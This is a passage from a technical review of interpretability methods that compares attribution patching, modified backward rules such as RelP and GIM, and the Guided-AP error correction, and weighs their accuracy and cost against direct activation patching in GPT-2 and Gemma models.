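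Their proposed workflow has a similar difficulty. It computes the reliability score for every component and corrects only those with high scores, which gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation on IOI in GPT-2. But the score contains the same curvature term as the correction, so anyone who has computed the score already has the one-step correction. The 28% appears to leave out the computation needed for the scores. The method therefore seems more useful for showing where the error comes from than for saving computation.

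### Modified backward rules

Relevance patching (RelP) and GIM change the backward pass. As Zhang and colleagues summarise them, RelP replaces gradients with other propagation coefficients, and GIM corrects the flow of gradients through softmax and normalisation. Both multiply the result by the change in activation, as attribution patching does. Nanda's suggestion to treat the scale in the final normalisation as a constant is a simple rule of the same kind.

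These methods avoid the repeated passes of integrated gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces integrated gradients with RelP when scoring both components and edges. *CircuitKIT* also includes RelP, but as a research method rather than a stable one.

A modified rule no longer computes the derivative of the model's output, so the result needn't match the effect of patching even when the patch is tiny. In Zhang and Wang's tests, GIM's estimates were worse than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, GIM's error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. Zhang and Wang note that GIM is meant to find faithful circuits, not to predict the effect of patching single components. The EAP-IG results also showed that a method can find faithful circuits but predict these effects poorly.

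### Learning the error from a few measurements

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, doesn't try to improve the derivative. It patches a few components, compares the measured effects with the estimates, and uses the differences to correct the estimates for everything else:

- For a measured component, the result is the measured effect.
- For any other component, it is the attribution patching estimate plus a correction c.

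On a single prompt, the correction c is the same for every unmeasured component in a layer. To find it, the method sorts the components by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups, and takes a random sample from each. It sets c to the median error across the whole sample, and uses the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

This works if most errors have the same sign and a similar size. Suppose five unmeasured components have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.60. Subtracting the median, 0.03, lowers the total error from 0.72 to 0.59. Subtracting the mean, 0.144, would raise it to 0.91, because the one large error inflates the mean and makes the correction too big for the other four components. The median correction only reduces the large error to 0.57, so the method also patches the components most likely to have large errors.

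With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, covering fewer than 2% of the layer's 14,336 neurons, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. These reductions are relative to a strong baseline that used the same running time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. The error fell by 11% to 24% in a 14-billion-parameter model and by 14% to 18% in a 32-billion-parameter model.

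The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks in Gemma.

These are modest gains on estimates that were already good. On factual completion, for example, the total error fell from roughly 1.6% to 1.2% of the total effect. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction does not help someone who only wants a list of them.

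Guided-AP can also use measurements from earlier prompts. Attribution patching often overestimates the same components on different prompts from the same task. To estimate a component's average effect over many prompts, Guided-AP corrects the attribution patching estimate by the component's average error in the earlier measurements, without patching anything on the new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79% in two models with seven and eight billion parameters.

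That figure isn't comparable with the 17% to 26%, because the baseline here was uncorrected attribution patching. The gain was also limited to factual completion. Subject–verb agreement showed no clear improvement, and the error rose by 52% on IOI in one of the models. Zhang and colleagues measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, so the errors they measured may not have been typical of that head. A correction only helps if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 halves it, but one of 0.25 makes it worse.

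They also tried learning from curvature, in a way that avoids a separate backward pass for each component. Let G be the table of second derivatives of the output score with respect to gates on the patches. They gave every component a random sign zᵢ, either +1 or −1, and computed a single Hessian-vector product, Gz. Multiplying each entry by its sign again gives

zᵢ(Gz)ᵢ = Gᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Gᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ

The first term is the component's own curvature, which OBD would have used. The other terms are interactions, which average out over repeated random signs. This reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 46%. Exact measurements reduced it more, but this method also helped in the IOI case where exact measurements had made the estimates worse.

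### When to patch instead

Corrections make the most sense when there are thousands of components. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads, so patching each one separately takes 144 forward passes per prompt and leaves no approximation error to correct.

Even in a layer of 14,336 neurons, patching the largest estimates can be enough. Zhang and colleagues measured how long it took in Gemma-2-9B to bring the total error below 1% of the total effect:

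| Task | Neurons patched without a correction | Time per layer | Guided-AP's time per layer | Guided-AP's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 32 | 0.4 s | 1.3 s | 0.7% |
| IOI | 2,416 | 16.4 s | 2.1 s | 0.9% |
| Factual completion | 5,664 | 21.8 s | 1.3 s | 1.2% |

On subject–verb agreement, patching 32 neurons was faster than learning a correction. On IOI, Guided-AP was almost eight times as fast. On factual completion, it was even faster but missed the accuracy target, and reaching it would have required patching more neurons.

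Corrections learned from earlier prompts save time only after enough prompts to make up for the time the measurements took. For average effects, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes 500 to 2,700 prompts in the cases where the correction helps. Many studies of a single behaviour use fewer, and for them it is better to spend the time on patching.

Patching is also the safer choice when a conclusion depends on a few particular components, since measuring those takes very little time. To find out what a group of components does, the experimenter has to remove them together. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, and Zhang and Wang's curvature term leaves out the interactions between components needed to predict the effect of removing them together.
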